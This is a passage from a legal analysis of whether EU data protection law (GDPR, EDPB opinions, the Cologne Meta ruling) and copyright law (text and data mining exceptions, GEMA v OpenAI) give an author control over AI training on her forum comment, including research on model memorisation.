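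The judges found that users could reasonably have expected the training only for posts made from 26 June 2024, when Meta had first planned to begin. They allowed Meta to use older posts anyway, because the people who wrote them could still object. They also considered the EU's declared aim of leading the world in trustworthy AI. BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR* reports that the judges thought a ban would fundamentally undermine that aim.

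The objection form did not help people whose data appeared in someone else's account, and Meta did not offer it for the accounts of institutions such as schools and companies. If the regional water authority had described the hydrologist's method on its public Facebook page and named her, she could not have used the form to keep that post out of the training data. The court accepted this gap because it considered the intrusion slight and any specific disadvantage unlikely.

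### Objections to the judgment and later developments

In a letter to Meta that May, noyb demanded that it ask users for consent instead of making them opt out. It argued that even if only 10 per cent of users agreed, Meta would have enough data for its AI to learn European languages. It also pointed out that the Court of Justice had already refused to let Meta rely on legitimate interests for personalised advertising. The Norwegian consumer council, Forbrukerrådet (2025), doubted that Meta could honour people's rights of access, rectification, erasure and objection. Brussels Signal's *Meta takes on European digital rights watchdog over user data* (2025) quotes Meta's reply that it was "fully compliant with EU data protection rules".

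The comparison with advertising is not decisive, because an advertiser uses a person's data to decide how to treat that person, whereas a developer usually wants the language and general knowledge in it. The argument for consent is stronger, because Meta has an account for every user and could ask each of them for consent. A developer that copies text from other people's websites usually has no contact with the people who wrote it.

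Pesch mainly criticises the court for trusting Meta and the DPC too readily. Two people who attended the hearing, one of them on the consumer centre's side, told Pesch that the court relied on a Meta manager's informal statements, which it wrongly described as formal affirmations. They said it also gave great weight to a one-page DPC press release from the night before. Hamburg's data protection commissioner told the court that he would start an urgent procedure against Meta, but dropped the plan after the judgment for the sake of a consistent European position. Pesch concedes that, by announcing the training and letting people object, Meta gave users more say than its rivals had.

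On 12 August 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein dismissed another application, from the Dutch foundation SOMI, because the matter was not urgent enough. It did not decide whether the training was lawful. The Cologne judgment is final only for the urgent proceedings, as heise online's *Urgent decision* explains, and the parties could still bring a full case. The Cologne judges indicated that a full case might require a reference to the Court of Justice, at least on sensitive data.

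noyb has not yet taken Meta's AI training to court. Its register of collective actions, which includes a case filed in June 2026, still lists the injunction as "Planned". Meta has meanwhile introduced new terms on the use of people's data for AI. Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, reported in October that people in the EU and the UK could object to certain uses "for now". That month the EU's member states also backed an amendment to the GDPR that, according to noyb's *AI* (2026), would create "massive loopholes for AI".

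### The legitimate interests test for scraped text

The Cologne judgment is an imperfect guide to the hydrologist's case because Meta was using posts from its own platforms, whereas a developer that copies her comment from an engineers' forum is scraping someone else's website. The court thought that scraping would intrude much further on people's rights, since safeguards such as Meta's objection form would not work. The EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping apply the same three conditions.

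The developer must describe its interest clearly. Building a conversational assistant can qualify as a legitimate interest. If the developer does not yet know how people will use a general-purpose model, the EDPB recommends at least stating the project's aim, including whether the project is commercial or scientific and whether the model is for internal or external use.

Necessity depends on whether a less intrusive method would work equally well. The EDPB suggests narrower collection criteria, synthetic data or pseudonymised data. A developer could plausibly argue that it needs the hydrologist's explanation of flood models, which is hard to replace, but it would have more trouble showing that it needs her name.

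The balancing test has to take account of people's interest in "retaining control over their own personal data". The EDPB gives the example of someone who publishes data for one purpose and finds that a developer has used it for training against their wishes, which is close to the hydrologist's complaint. The EDPB also mentions that people may censor themselves if they fear that an AI model could identify them. It does not mention professional credit or lost income, but its list of interests is open-ended, so she could argue for both. However, the EDPB gives more weight to sensitive or private data, and a technical comment that she published herself is not sensitive.

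If the person's interests would otherwise outweigh the developer's, the developer can still change the outcome by adding safeguards beyond those the GDPR already requires. The EDPB suggests, among other things, publishing an updated list of scraped websites, removing duplicates so that the model memorises less, and letting people object before any data is collected.

The EDPB gives two examples of how the balancing test might apply. A company that collects voice recordings to build a voice generator without additional measures cannot rely on legitimate interests. A company that builds a text model will generally pass the test if it uses only freely accessible material that people have clearly made public, respects opt-outs under copyright law, limits memorisation, names its sources and makes it easier for people to exercise their rights. The second company could train on the hydrologist's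 comment without asking her.

### Robots.txt files and login walls

Under the draft, the principle of data minimisation means that a developer should exclude websites that clearly oppose scraping, whether through robots.txt, a similar file or a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep automated visitors out). These measures also affect what users can reasonably expect. Users can reasonably expect a developer to take their posts if the platform is open to everyone, permits scraping and warns them about it, but not if it blocks crawlers and tells them that it does not allow AI training on their data.

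People's expectations are only one factor in whether scraping is lawful, so the presence of a robots.txt file does not automatically make it unlawful. The lack of such a file does not amount to consent either. The court in Cologne allowed Meta to use posts from before June 2024 even though the people who wrote them could not have expected this use, but it relied on their chance to object. A scraper that ignores a robots.txt file and offers no way to object would have a much weaker case.

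As a safeguard, the EDPB suggests leaving out personal data that visitors can see only after logging in. It also recommends caution with pages that anyone can open if the people whose data appears on them could not reasonably know the pages are public.

The hydrologist's legal position therefore depends partly on decisions the forum's operator makes. She could move to a forum that requires a login, which would make scraping harder to justify. But fewer engineers would read her comment there and learn that the method was hers.

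### Notice and access

Article 13 requires a company to inform people when it collects data directly from them, as Meta did. Article 14 applies to a developer that gets the data elsewhere. The developer normally has to tell each person within a month what data it has, where the data came from and what it will do with the data.

Article 14(5)(b) makes an exception to the duty to inform people individually if doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB warns developers not to rely on this exception routinely, and asks them to weigh the effort against how not being told would affect people. Developers make this assessment for the dataset as a whole, considering the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards in place.

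In one of the EDPB's examples, a developer collects twenty years of posts from social media and forums, without direct identifiers, and has no way to contact the people who wrote them. A public notice is enough if the developer also takes other protective measures, such as leaving out pages that directly identify people. In another example, a developer collects two years of discussions among 5,000 members of a closed group, with their full names and email addresses, and has to inform each member.

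The hydrologist's comment falls between these examples. It is recent and signed, but it may be one of billions of documents. A developer that crawls the whole web could probably rely on a public notice, but one that collected her forum's posts to build a specialist engineering model, and had the members' email addresses, probably could not.

The public notice should identify the sources as precisely as possible. The EDPB considers it good practice to publish a searchable list of the addresses of scraped pages, with the dates of collection. If developers did this, a person who had posted on a forum could check whether it was scraped.

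Otherwise she can make an access request under Article 15. The developer must tell her whether it is processing her data. If so, it must give her a copy and tell her the purposes of the processing, the recipients or categories of recipient, and any available information about the data's source. It has one month to respond, and can extend this by two months for complex requests. Her right to a copy must not adversely affect other people's rights, including trade secrets and intellectual property.

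A developer may reply that it cannot tell which texts an author wrote. Under Article 11, a controller that does not need to identify people is not obliged to collect more information just to comply with the GDPR. If it can show that it cannot identify the author, Articles 15 to 20 do not apply unless she supplies information that lets it identify her. An author can do this more easily than someone whom a text merely mentions, because she can send the developer the web address and exact wording of her posts, along with proof that the forum account is hers. The developer can then search the corpus for one of her sentences.

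Access is less useful once the developer has deleted the corpus, because there may be no text left to copy. Article 15 does not clearly require the developer to work out whether her comment influenced a particular answer, and Kandpal and colleagues observe that doing so remains a research problem.

### Objection and erasure

Article 21 lets the hydrologist object to processing based on legitimate interests "on grounds relating to his or her particular situation". The developer must then stop using her data unless it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override her interests, or needs the data for legal claims. A tie would therefore favour her, not the developer as in the original balancing test. While they dispute the objection, she can ask the developer under Article 18 to restrict its use of the data.

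It is unclear whether a wish for credit or payment counts as a "particular situation", since most professional authors could say the same. She would have a more specific reason if, for example, her comment had revealed which clients she was advising. The EDPB suggests a right to object in advance, at the person's own discretion, under which she would not need to give such a reason. But the EDPB only recommends this safeguard, and a developer may choose others.

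Article 17 entitles her to have the data erased if her objection succeeds, or if the developer processed the data unlawfully or no longer needs it. Article 19 requires the developer to pass the request on to anyone it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. That matters for a published corpus, which thousands of people may have downloaded.

Article 17(3) lists exceptions to the right to erasure, including processing that is necessary for legal claims. If authors sue a developer over copyright, the developer might therefore have to keep its corpus as evidence, even if some of them want their texts deleted.

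Personal data is easier to remove from the training corpus than from the trained model. The EDPB acknowledges that developers cannot easily delete it from a model with current technology, and whether the model still contains such data is disputed separately. noyb complained that Meta accepted objections only until training started, and that it could hardly recall a model like Llama once it had released it for anyone to download. In Cologne, Meta told the court that it would leave such data out of future training, so the information would gradually fade. The court thought this reduced the danger of irreversible harm, but it does little for someone whose work has already helped to improve the model.

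For sensitive data, the EDPB expects developers to filter a model's output and, in the longer term, to consider "unlearning", which means techniques for removing the influence of particular data from a model. A filter might stop a chatbot from repeating the hydrologist's name or a sentence from her comment, but it would not stop the chatbot from recommending her method.

### Research and freedom of expression

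Her rights are weaker against a research project. Article 89 allows EU or national law to restrict the rights of access, rectification, restriction and objection for scientific research and statistics, if those rights would make the project impossible or seriously hamper it and the project has suitable safeguards. Article 17(3)(d) contains a similar exception to the right to erasure. Under Recital 159, scientific research includes privately funded work and technological development, so a company might try to rely on these rules. A university that trains an open model to study language has a better claim than a company that employs researchers but is improving a product.

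Article 85 requires member states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, including journalism and academic writing. They can exempt such work from many of the GDPR's rules, and the exemptions differ between countries. Article 17(3)(a) also limits the right to erasure to protect freedom of expression. These provisions would help another engineer who quotes the hydrologist's comment to criticise it. A developer who copies the comment into a corpus expresses nothing about the method, but might argue that its model helps the public obtain information.

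### Compensation

Article 82 gives people a right to compensation for material or non-material damage caused by a breach of the GDPR. In 2023, the Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (C-300/21) that the claimant must have suffered some damage beyond the breach itself, though the damage does not have to be serious.

Losing control of personal data can be enough for compensation. *Löschungs- und Schadensersatzansprüche bei Verarbeitung personenbezogener Daten durch Plattformen und Drittanbieter-Tools* (2025), a judgment of the Munich Higher Regional Court (OLG München), treats €500 as potentially appropriate where third-party tools caused such a loss. The case was not about AI training. noyb used the same sum to estimate Meta's potential liability at around €200 billion, based on €500 for each of about 400 million European users. The estimate assumes that the training was unlawful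 and that every user could prove damage, which no court has yet accepted.

If the hydrologist won €500, it would be because a developer had mishandled her data. The quality of her method would not affect the award. She might claim a lost licence fee as material damage, but she would have to prove that the breach caused the loss and that someone would otherwise have paid her. If the training was lawful, she cannot claim compensation under Article 82, however much the developer earns.

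### Objection and erasure as indirect control

The GDPR does not give the hydrologist a right to be named as the source of her method, a share of the revenue from it or a veto over other people's use of it. Article 16 comes closest to a right of credit, because it lets people have personal data completed if it is incomplete for the purpose of the processing. She could argue that her comment is incomplete without her name, but a developer does not need her name to teach a model about floods.

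Objection and erasure arguably give authors much of this control in practice. If an author's objection reaches the developer before training, it can keep her comment out of the corpus, whatever her real motive. If enough specialists object, a developer may find it cheaper to pay for their cooperation than to handle their requests. Collective action could add pressure, since noyb maintains that an injunction could force Meta to delete an unlawfully trained system.

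This argument is strongest when a developer wants a small, valuable collection by authors it can identify, such as the posts on a specialist forum. The authors can find out about the plan and act together, and their objections could make the collection much less useful. The argument is weak for a general web corpus, where leaving out one comment makes almost no difference to the developer.

Even in a small collection, her control extends only to her personal data. If a colleague's blog describes her method and credits her, she might get the sentence that names her removed, but she could not use the GDPR to remove the description of her method. A successful objection would leave the method in the collection without the credit she wanted.

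Data protection law does not let a person sell lasting permission to use her data. A developer could pay her to consent to the training, but she could withdraw that consent at any time under Article 7(3). Withdrawal would not make earlier training unlawful. A developer that wants certainty would ask for a copyright licence instead, perhaps from the publisher rather than from her.

She might also ask the forum to delete her original comment so that no other developer could copy it. But if a company already holds the text without her name, it may be able to show that it can no longer identify her once the page showing her name and any reposts are gone. The GDPR would then give her no right to have the company's copy erased.

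## Whether a trained model still holds personal data

After training, a developer can delete the corpus and keep only the model. If the model still contains the hydrologist's personal data, she may have rights against the developer and against other companies that use the model. Otherwise the GDPR gives her no claim over the model itself. European regulators disagree about whether a trained model contains personal data, partly because it stores what it has learned in a form that looks nothing like text.

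### From text to weights

A program first splits the training text into tokens, which are usually shorter than a word but longer than a letter, and replaces each token with a number. In an example from the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), the name Mia Müller becomes the four tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller".

The model represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of calculation. The results depend on billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts slightly as the model learns to predict the next token.

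The hydrologist's comment would change many weights by tiny amounts, as would every other document. Most of what remains is general, such as which words tend to occur together in writing about floods. But if the same passage appears many times in the training data, the changes add up and the model may become able to reproduce it word for word, which is called memorisation.

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, describes evidence that models can piece a passage together from partly overlapping versions, even without identical copies, and that simple, predictable text is easier to memorise. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found that larger models tend to memorise more. The memorisation rate was nearly 10 per cent for StarCoder, a family of models for programming, and much lower for other families. OLMo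 3 had a lower rate than OLMo 2 at the same sizes, so better models do not necessarily memorise more. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that much of the memorisation in the Pythia models happened early in training.

### How much text models reproduce

Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, tested models whose training data is entirely public, so they could check every output against it. The models were Comma, trained on text from the Common Pile; DFM Decoder, which other developers made by training Comma further, mainly on Danish; and the 32-billion-weight version of OLMo 3. The researchers counted outputs that repeated a passage of at least 50 tokens, roughly forty words, from the training data.

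When the prompts were everyday sentences, 0.4 to 0.9 per cent of outputs contained such a passage. The figure rose to 1.4 to 2.8 per cent for sentences that resembled the training material, and to 9.0 to 13.6 per cent for prompts designed to extract training text. With no prompt at all, it ranged from 1.9 per cent for DFM Decoder, checked against the Common Pile, to 41.4 per cent for OLMo 3. Most of the training text produced without a prompt was code, software licences and page templates, which rarely reveal much about anyone.

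Comma was much more likely to reproduce text that was repeated in its training corpus. With the targeted prompts, it correctly continued the original document in 0.9 per cent of outputs if the text occurred once in the corpus, and in 48.5 per cent if it occurred ten or more times, although only 26 prompts fell into the second group. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual European model, describes a similar pattern. The model's developers tested 965 training documents and found that its continuations generally differed in wording from the originals. One of the few texts they flagged was an Estonian medical instruction that the corpus contained several times, including in translation.

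A comment that appears on only one forum is therefore much less likely to survive word for word than one that dozens of websites have reposted, but it still could. With no prompt, 6.6 per cent of Comma's outputs contained a long passage that occurred only once in its corpus, though some of these passages may have had near-copies elsewhere.

A match does not always prove memorisation, because a model may produce predictable text without having memorised it. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) compared OLMo 3 with a reference model on Python functions, which are short pieces of code. OLMo 3 reproduced 1.6 per cent of them almost word for word, and the reference model reproduced 1.2 per cent. Only 0.5 per cent met the test for memorisation, which required a match from OLMo 3 and none from the reference model.

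Barmina and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for chatbots, because they tested models before the further training that turns them into assistants. They also looked only for matching words, so they would have missed a paraphrase of the hydrologist's method.

### Hamburg's argument that models store no personal data

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection concluded in July 2024 that "no personal data is stored in LLMs". The authority reasoned that a token such as "ller" contains no information about a person named Mia Müller, and that the weights record only how language fragments relate to one another. In the cases the Court of Justice had decided, by contrast, information such as an IP address or an exam script served to identify or assess a particular person.

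The authority accepted that people had got models to reproduce training data, but doubted that this changed the legal position. It said that reproduction typically required targeted attacks, which took expertise, time and money and might be illegal under German law. An attacker would also need the training data to confirm that an output came from it. Such means might therefore not be "reasonably likely to be used".

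Denmark's data protection authority had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report containing only aggregated results. Both authorities' view is reasonable for most of what a model learns. For example, the word patterns it extracts from thousands of texts about floods are not information about the people who wrote them.

The argument is weaker for memorised passages. A single letter in Peter Nowak's exam script did not relate to him either, but the whole script did. OLMo 3 reproduced long passages without any prompt, so it is also hard to maintain that reproduction takes a targeted attack. Nobody needs the whole corpus to recognise the hydrologist's comment if a search engine still finds the original. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model that memorises personal data could itself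 be personal data.

### The EDPB's test

In its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024), the EDPB disagreed with Hamburg's data protection authority. It said that information from the training data may be "absorbed" in a model's weights. Such information can still relate to a person, even if it takes software to reveal the connection.

A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of getting any person's training data out of it is "insignificant". This applies both to extracting the data directly from the model and to obtaining it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. The assessment of each likelihood must take into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

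Authorities have to decide case by case whether a trained model still holds personal data. They may expect more testing for a model that anyone can download than for one that only a company's employees can use. A developer can support its claim that the model holds none by showing that it chose its sources carefully, removed unnecessary personal data, and used training methods that limit how much any one record affects the model. It can also test the model against known attacks, but a good result is evidence only about those attacks. An authority that finds the documentation unconvincing may find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

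The EDPB's approach is more persuasive because it depends on what people can get out of a model rather than on what the weights look like. But it gives no numerical threshold for anonymity. A model that rarely reproduced personal data on average would still not be anonymous if one identifiable person's data came out easily, so it is very hard to prove that a model trained on the open web is anonymous.

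Hamburg agrees that training on personal data must comply with the GDPR and that people have rights over what a chatbot says about them. The authorities disagree about whether the trained model itself, as distinct from its output, holds personal data.

### National positions since the opinion

Germany's federal data protection authority, the BfDI (2025), sided with the EDPB on the facts. In July 2025 it said that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data, word for word or in substance. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* quotes its view that "complete anonymization of AI models is generally not reliably possible".

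The BfDI then consulted companies, researchers, public bodies and campaigners. Bortnikov and Gosten (2026) presented the 30 responses on its behalf in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*. One sixth of respondents considered language models always anonymous, one sixth considered them never anonymous, and two thirds wanted the risk assessed case by case. Bortnikov and Gosten pointed out that the first view contradicts the EDPB's opinion. Respondents also disagreed about the risk of extraction, which was described as real or high in 37 per cent of the answers and as low in 27 per cent. More than half the responses came from business, and the figures reflect participants' opinions rather than measurements of how often models reveal personal data.

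A Munich court has meanwhile found, in the copyright case GEMA v OpenAI, that a model had memorised song lyrics.

### A reproduced passage

The hydrologist's comment could leave three kinds of trace in a model, and the definition of personal data applies differently to each.

The trained model might reproduce a passage in which she argues that a standard flood model underestimates peaks on small rivers. The passage states her opinion, so it is personal data as long as her name or a web search identifies her, just like a copy of the comment in a corpus. In that case, the trained model is not anonymous if people can realistically obtain the passage from it.

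Bortnikov and Gosten define memorisation broadly enough to include text that reproduces the meaning of the training data in other words. On that definition, a paraphrase of a professional's opinion could also count as memorised. The paraphrase would be personal data only if someone could work out whose opinion it was.

### A statement that links her name to the idea

A chatbot might instead say that she proposed the method. This is the clearest case, because the statement names her and describes something she did. The model could have learned the connection from other people's articles without memorising her comment.

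A user can also identify the inventor without already knowing her name. VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* gives the example of asking a chatbot who heads the Swiss data protection authority. The law firm regards the prompt as the means of identification, and would assess for each application how likely someone is to use such a prompt. An engineer who wants to cite the method could easily ask who invented it.

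Such a statement can be personal data even if it is false. noyb complained about ChatGPT after it wrongly claimed that a Norwegian man had murdered two of his children, in an answer that also included details resembling his real life. The Irish regulator is now handling the complaint, according to Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026). If a chatbot attributed a discredited method to the hydrologist, she could ask the company to correct it. It would be harder for her to get a correction if the chatbot credited her method to a colleague without mentioning her, because that statement is about the colleague.

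A correct answer does not prove that the model retained her name, because many chatbots search the web or a database before they answer and may have found it there. Hamburg's distinction between a model and the larger system around it is useful because, in that case, the company could remove the source from the system without changing the model.

### A general skill learned partly from her

The third trace is the trained model's ability to calibrate flood models. Suppose someone asks for help with a small river, and the chatbot recommends running the flood model many times with different soil settings and keeping the runs that best match past floods. The chatbot may have learned this partly from her comment and partly from textbooks, manuals and other engineers.

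The advice is about flood models. It does not describe her, and nobody is using it to assess or influence her. Nothing in it distinguishes her from the thousands of others whose writing helped the model learn the subject. The skill therefore has no identifiable data subject, even though real people's work went into it.

The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation compare results obtained with and without one person's records, and this comparison helps to test the conclusion. If a developer retrained the model without her comment, the model would probably give the same advice, because other sources describe similar methods. In that case, the advice would not depend on her data.

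The hydrologist's case is strongest if the model stops giving the advice when her comment is removed from the training data. That would show that her contribution mattered, and it might be a good argument for paying her. But the EDPB's test is whether someone can infer something about a particular person, and a recommendation about soil settings still reveals nothing about her. A developer's record that her comment had produced this ability would be personal data, but the ability itself would not.

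The EDPB says, however, that a model adapted with recordings of someone's voice to mimic it can't be anonymous. The same reasoning would probably apply to a chatbot trained to answer questions as the hydrologist would, because it is meant to reproduce how a particular person thinks.

### What can be erased from a model

On Hamburg's view, the hydrologist can ask the company running a chatbot to correct or erase her data in the chatbot's inputs and outputs, but she cannot demand changes to the model. The EDPB takes the view that her right to erasure can extend to the model, but only if the model holds her own data.

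If a developer trained the model unlawfully, an authority may fine it, temporarily restrict the processing or order it to delete part of the dataset. If partial deletion is impossible, the authority may order it to delete the whole dataset or even the model. Any such order must be proportionate, taking into account the risk to people, the gravity of the breach, the amount of data and the cost of the remedy. An authority is therefore very unlikely to order the destruction of a large model over one technical comment.

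More limited deletion is difficult because no particular weight holds her comment. In the BfDI's consultation, 76 per cent of the answers on people's rights favoured measures around the model, such as filters on its output. Bortnikov and Gosten summarise this approach as treating the symptoms. Only 4 per cent thought unlearning techniques were usable. Some respondents said effective deletion would require removing the data from the corpus and retraining the model, which others considered too expensive.

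She also cannot count on her data gradually fading from the model once it is left out of future training, as Meta predicted in Cologne. Barmina and colleagues found only a modest effect when they compared Comma with DFM Decoder. On the same targeted prompts, the share of outputs with a long passage from the Common Pile fell from 13.6 per cent for Comma to 11.4 per cent for DFM Decoder. This comparison does not directly test Meta's claim, because the later training was short and a third of its material still came from the Common Pile.

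Even good unlearning techniques may not remove an idea. One respondent to the BfDI observed that a developer could remove every official picture of Mickey Mouse and the model would probably still retain the character from copies and references. Similarly, if other engineers have described an engineer's calibration method, the model would probably retain it even after the developer removed that engineer's own description.

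### Companies that deploy an unlawfully trained model

Suppose an engineering firm licenses a model and later learns that the developer had no legal basis for copying the hydrologist's forum. According to the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection, only the developer is responsible for the breach, which does not affect the firm's right to use the model.

The EDPB agrees only if the model is anonymous and the firm's use of it involves no personal data. The GDPR then does not apply to that use, so the earlier breach should not affect it. The developer's assurance that the model is anonymous is not enough. The GDPR applies separately to any personal data that employees later type into the system.

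If the model retains personal data, the firm has to show that its own processing is lawful. The EDPB expects the firm to check where the training data came from and whether a court or authority has found a breach, and to check more thoroughly where the risks are greater. If the firm relies on legitimate interests, the developer's breach counts against it in the balancing test, although filters that limit access to the data may help.

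Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* warns that examining how someone else trained a model takes considerable effort. It may be impossible, since none of the providers whose summaries AIAL assessed had named the websites they crawled. A firm that can't examine the training would probably have to rely on published findings, the developer's documents and promises in its contract.

An authority can still penalise the developer for the original copying. But unless it orders the model's deletion, the developer and its customers can keep using whatever the model learned from the hydrologist's comment.

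## Copyright: protection of the text but not of the idea

Copyright can give the hydrologist a right over her comment whether or not anyone can identify her. She gets it by writing the comment, without having to register anything, and in the EU it lasts until 70 years after her death. Others need her permission to copy the text unless an exception applies. Copyright therefore offers more than data protection does to an author who wants control or payment, but it does not cover the calibration method she describes.

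### Why the method falls outside copyright

Copyright covers the expression of an idea and not the idea itself. This rule, known as the idea–expression distinction, binds every member of the World Trade Organization through Article 9(2) of the TRIPS agreement on intellectual property, which excludes "ideas, procedures, methods of operation or mathematical concepts as such" from copyright protection. A way of calibrating a flood model is a procedure, and any formula in it is a mathematical concept.

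The Court of Justice applied the distinction in 2012, in SAS Institute v World Programming (C-406/10). SAS Institute sold statistical software, and its customers wrote their own programs to run on it. World Programming wrote a rival product that ran the same programs and gave the same results. It had bought a licence and studied how the software behaved, without seeing the source code. The Court held that what a program does is not a form of expression, so copyright in the program does not cover it. The Court reasoned that protecting it would let a company monopolise ideas at the expense of technological progress.

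SAS also complained that World Programming had copied from its manuals. The Court said that the commands and mathematical concepts in a manual were not protected in isolation, but that an author could be original in choosing, ordering and combining them. When the case returned to England, the High Court rejected nearly all of SAS's claims. It found that World Programming was free to reproduce what the software did, but that its manual had copied too much of SAS's description of it.

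Even a short, non-literary text can qualify for copyright protection. In Infopaq (C-5/08, 2009), a Danish media-monitoring company scanned newspapers and printed each search term with the five words on either side. The Court held that copyright protects a text if it is its author's own intellectual creation, and that even an 11-word extract could meet this test. It left the Danish courts to decide whether these extracts did. The European Parliament's resolution *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), discussed below, adds the second condition from the Court's case law, that the creation must be expressed precisely and objectively enough for others to identify it.

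Technical writing sometimes fails the originality test. In Funke Medien (C-469/17), a 2019 case about German military reports, the Court said that a purely informative document is not original if the information in it determines its wording. "Run the model 500 times and keep the ten best runs" is probably unprotected because there are few other ways to say it. But the hydrologist's comment as a whole is very likely protected, because she had many choices in writing 600 words about why the usual method fails on small rivers, such as which examples to use and in what order.

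Another engineer who explains the method in new words takes only the idea, which copyright does not protect. Changing a few words but keeping the first engineer's examples and the order of her argument may infringe her copyright, because those choices are part of her expression.

### The exceptions for text and data mining

A developer copies her text when it builds a corpus and again when it processes the corpus for training. Verfassungsblog (2025) separates this copying from two other copyright problems, the status of the trained model and of its output. In the EU, copying for training is generally illegal unless an exception allows it, and the developer will usually rely on one of two exceptions in the copyright directive (Directive 2019/790).

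Both exceptions cover text and data mining, which the directive defines as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data "in order to generate information", such as patterns and trends. Article 3 lets universities, other research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Authors and publishers cannot opt out, and a contract cannot override the exception.

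Article 4 lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, including for commercial purposes, and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. It does not apply if the rightholder has expressly reserved the right to mine the work. For material publicly available online, the reservation should be in an appropriate form, such as a machine-readable one. Neither article requires the developer to pay authors or name them.

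Unlike a person objecting under the GDPR, a rightholder who makes a reservation does not have to give a reason, and the developer cannot override the reservation by showing that its own interests are stronger. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act reinforces reservations by requiring providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting them, as the European Commission explains in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models have also promised that their crawlers will obey robots.txt.

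Refusing permission for mining is easier for a website than for an individual. The hydrologist probably still owns the copyright in her comment, since forums usually ask only for a licence, but she does not control the forum's robots.txt file. She could add a sentence to her comment refusing permission, but it is disputed whether that would count. In a photographer's case against the dataset organisation LAION, a Hamburg court suggested in 2024 that software might be able to read a reservation written in ordinary language. In December 2025, the appeal court was not persuaded that this had been possible in 2021, when LAION copied the photograph. The argument is stronger for copying done now, because language models can interpret such a sentence.

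*Key Issues* (2026), a submission by Creative Commons, which publishes the best-known open licences, says that there is no agreed standard for reserving rights and that developers do not respect existing tools. It calls for an EU register of opt-outs. The European Commission is completing a study of such a register, which would use digital fingerprints to recognise copies of a work wherever they appear. The register would suit the hydrologist better than robots.txt, because her reservation would follow her text to other websites. But a fingerprint of her wording would probably not detect a restatement of her method, which anyone may mine anyway.

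Authors also need to know whether a developer has copied their work. According to the Commission, the public summary of training content that Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires should:

- describe the public and private datasets and list the large public ones;
- name the crawlers and the period in which they collected material;
- describe the type of content they collected;
- list the top 10 per cent of the domains scraped, or for smaller companies the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

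A provider that follows the Commission's template might still not list a small engineering forum, since the forum could easily fall outside the top 10 per cent. The Commission only recommends that providers answer rightholders who ask about a particular domain.

### Song lyrics in GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA, a German collecting society that licenses music on behalf of songwriters and publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over song lyrics by nine well-known German authors, including those of the pop hit "Atemlos". GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them word for word in response to simple requests (Taylor Wessing, *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025).

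OpenAI replied that its models contain statistical correlations drawn from all their training data, not copies of particular texts. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, OpenAI also argued that any lyrics in the output resulted from users' prompts, which it did not control, and that the text and data mining exceptions covered its use in any event.

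The Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA on 11 November 2025. It found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in a form from which they could be reproduced. Part of the evidence was the probability the models assigned to each successive token of the lyrics, which was "often close to 100%" according to a passage quoted in Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. The court held that memorising the lyrics was an act of reproduction, even though they were stored as weights and not as readable text, and that displaying them to a user was also an act of reproduction.

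The court accepted that the mining exception could cover the copies a developer makes while assembling training data. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, reports that the court did not extend the exception to training the model. In Mondaq's slightly narrower account of the reasoning, mining means analysing works to obtain information, and a work that stays in the finished model no longer serves any analysis. If that was the decisive reason, the judgment applies to works that a model retains, and does not necessarily make it unlawful to train on a text that only slightly influences the weights.

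The court ruled that OpenAI owed GEMA damages and had to give it information about its use of the lyrics. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that the court also issued an injunction barring OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics or storing them on infrastructure in Germany. The court dismissed a claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

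OpenAI's appeal to the Higher Regional Court in Munich was still pending on 31 July 2026, when the regional court whose judgment it had appealed ruled for GEMA against Suno, a company whose AI generates music. *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports that the Suno case concerned six songs, including "Forever Young", which Suno admitted using during development. The Suno judgment was not final either.

Wyczik (2025), in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the Munich court mistook AI training for copying. The objection is somewhat persuasive where a model retains a phrase by accident and nobody can easily retrieve it, but less so for the lyrics in this case, which users could obtain by asking for them.

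The hydrologist could use the Munich court's reasoning only if a model reproduced her wording. That is less likely for a comment on one forum than for famous lyrics that appear on many websites. Osborne Clarke's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025) describes the infringing output as containing "essential and original elements" of the lyrics. A chatbot that recommends her method in different words reproduces none of the elements that copyright protects.

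### The English case about photographs

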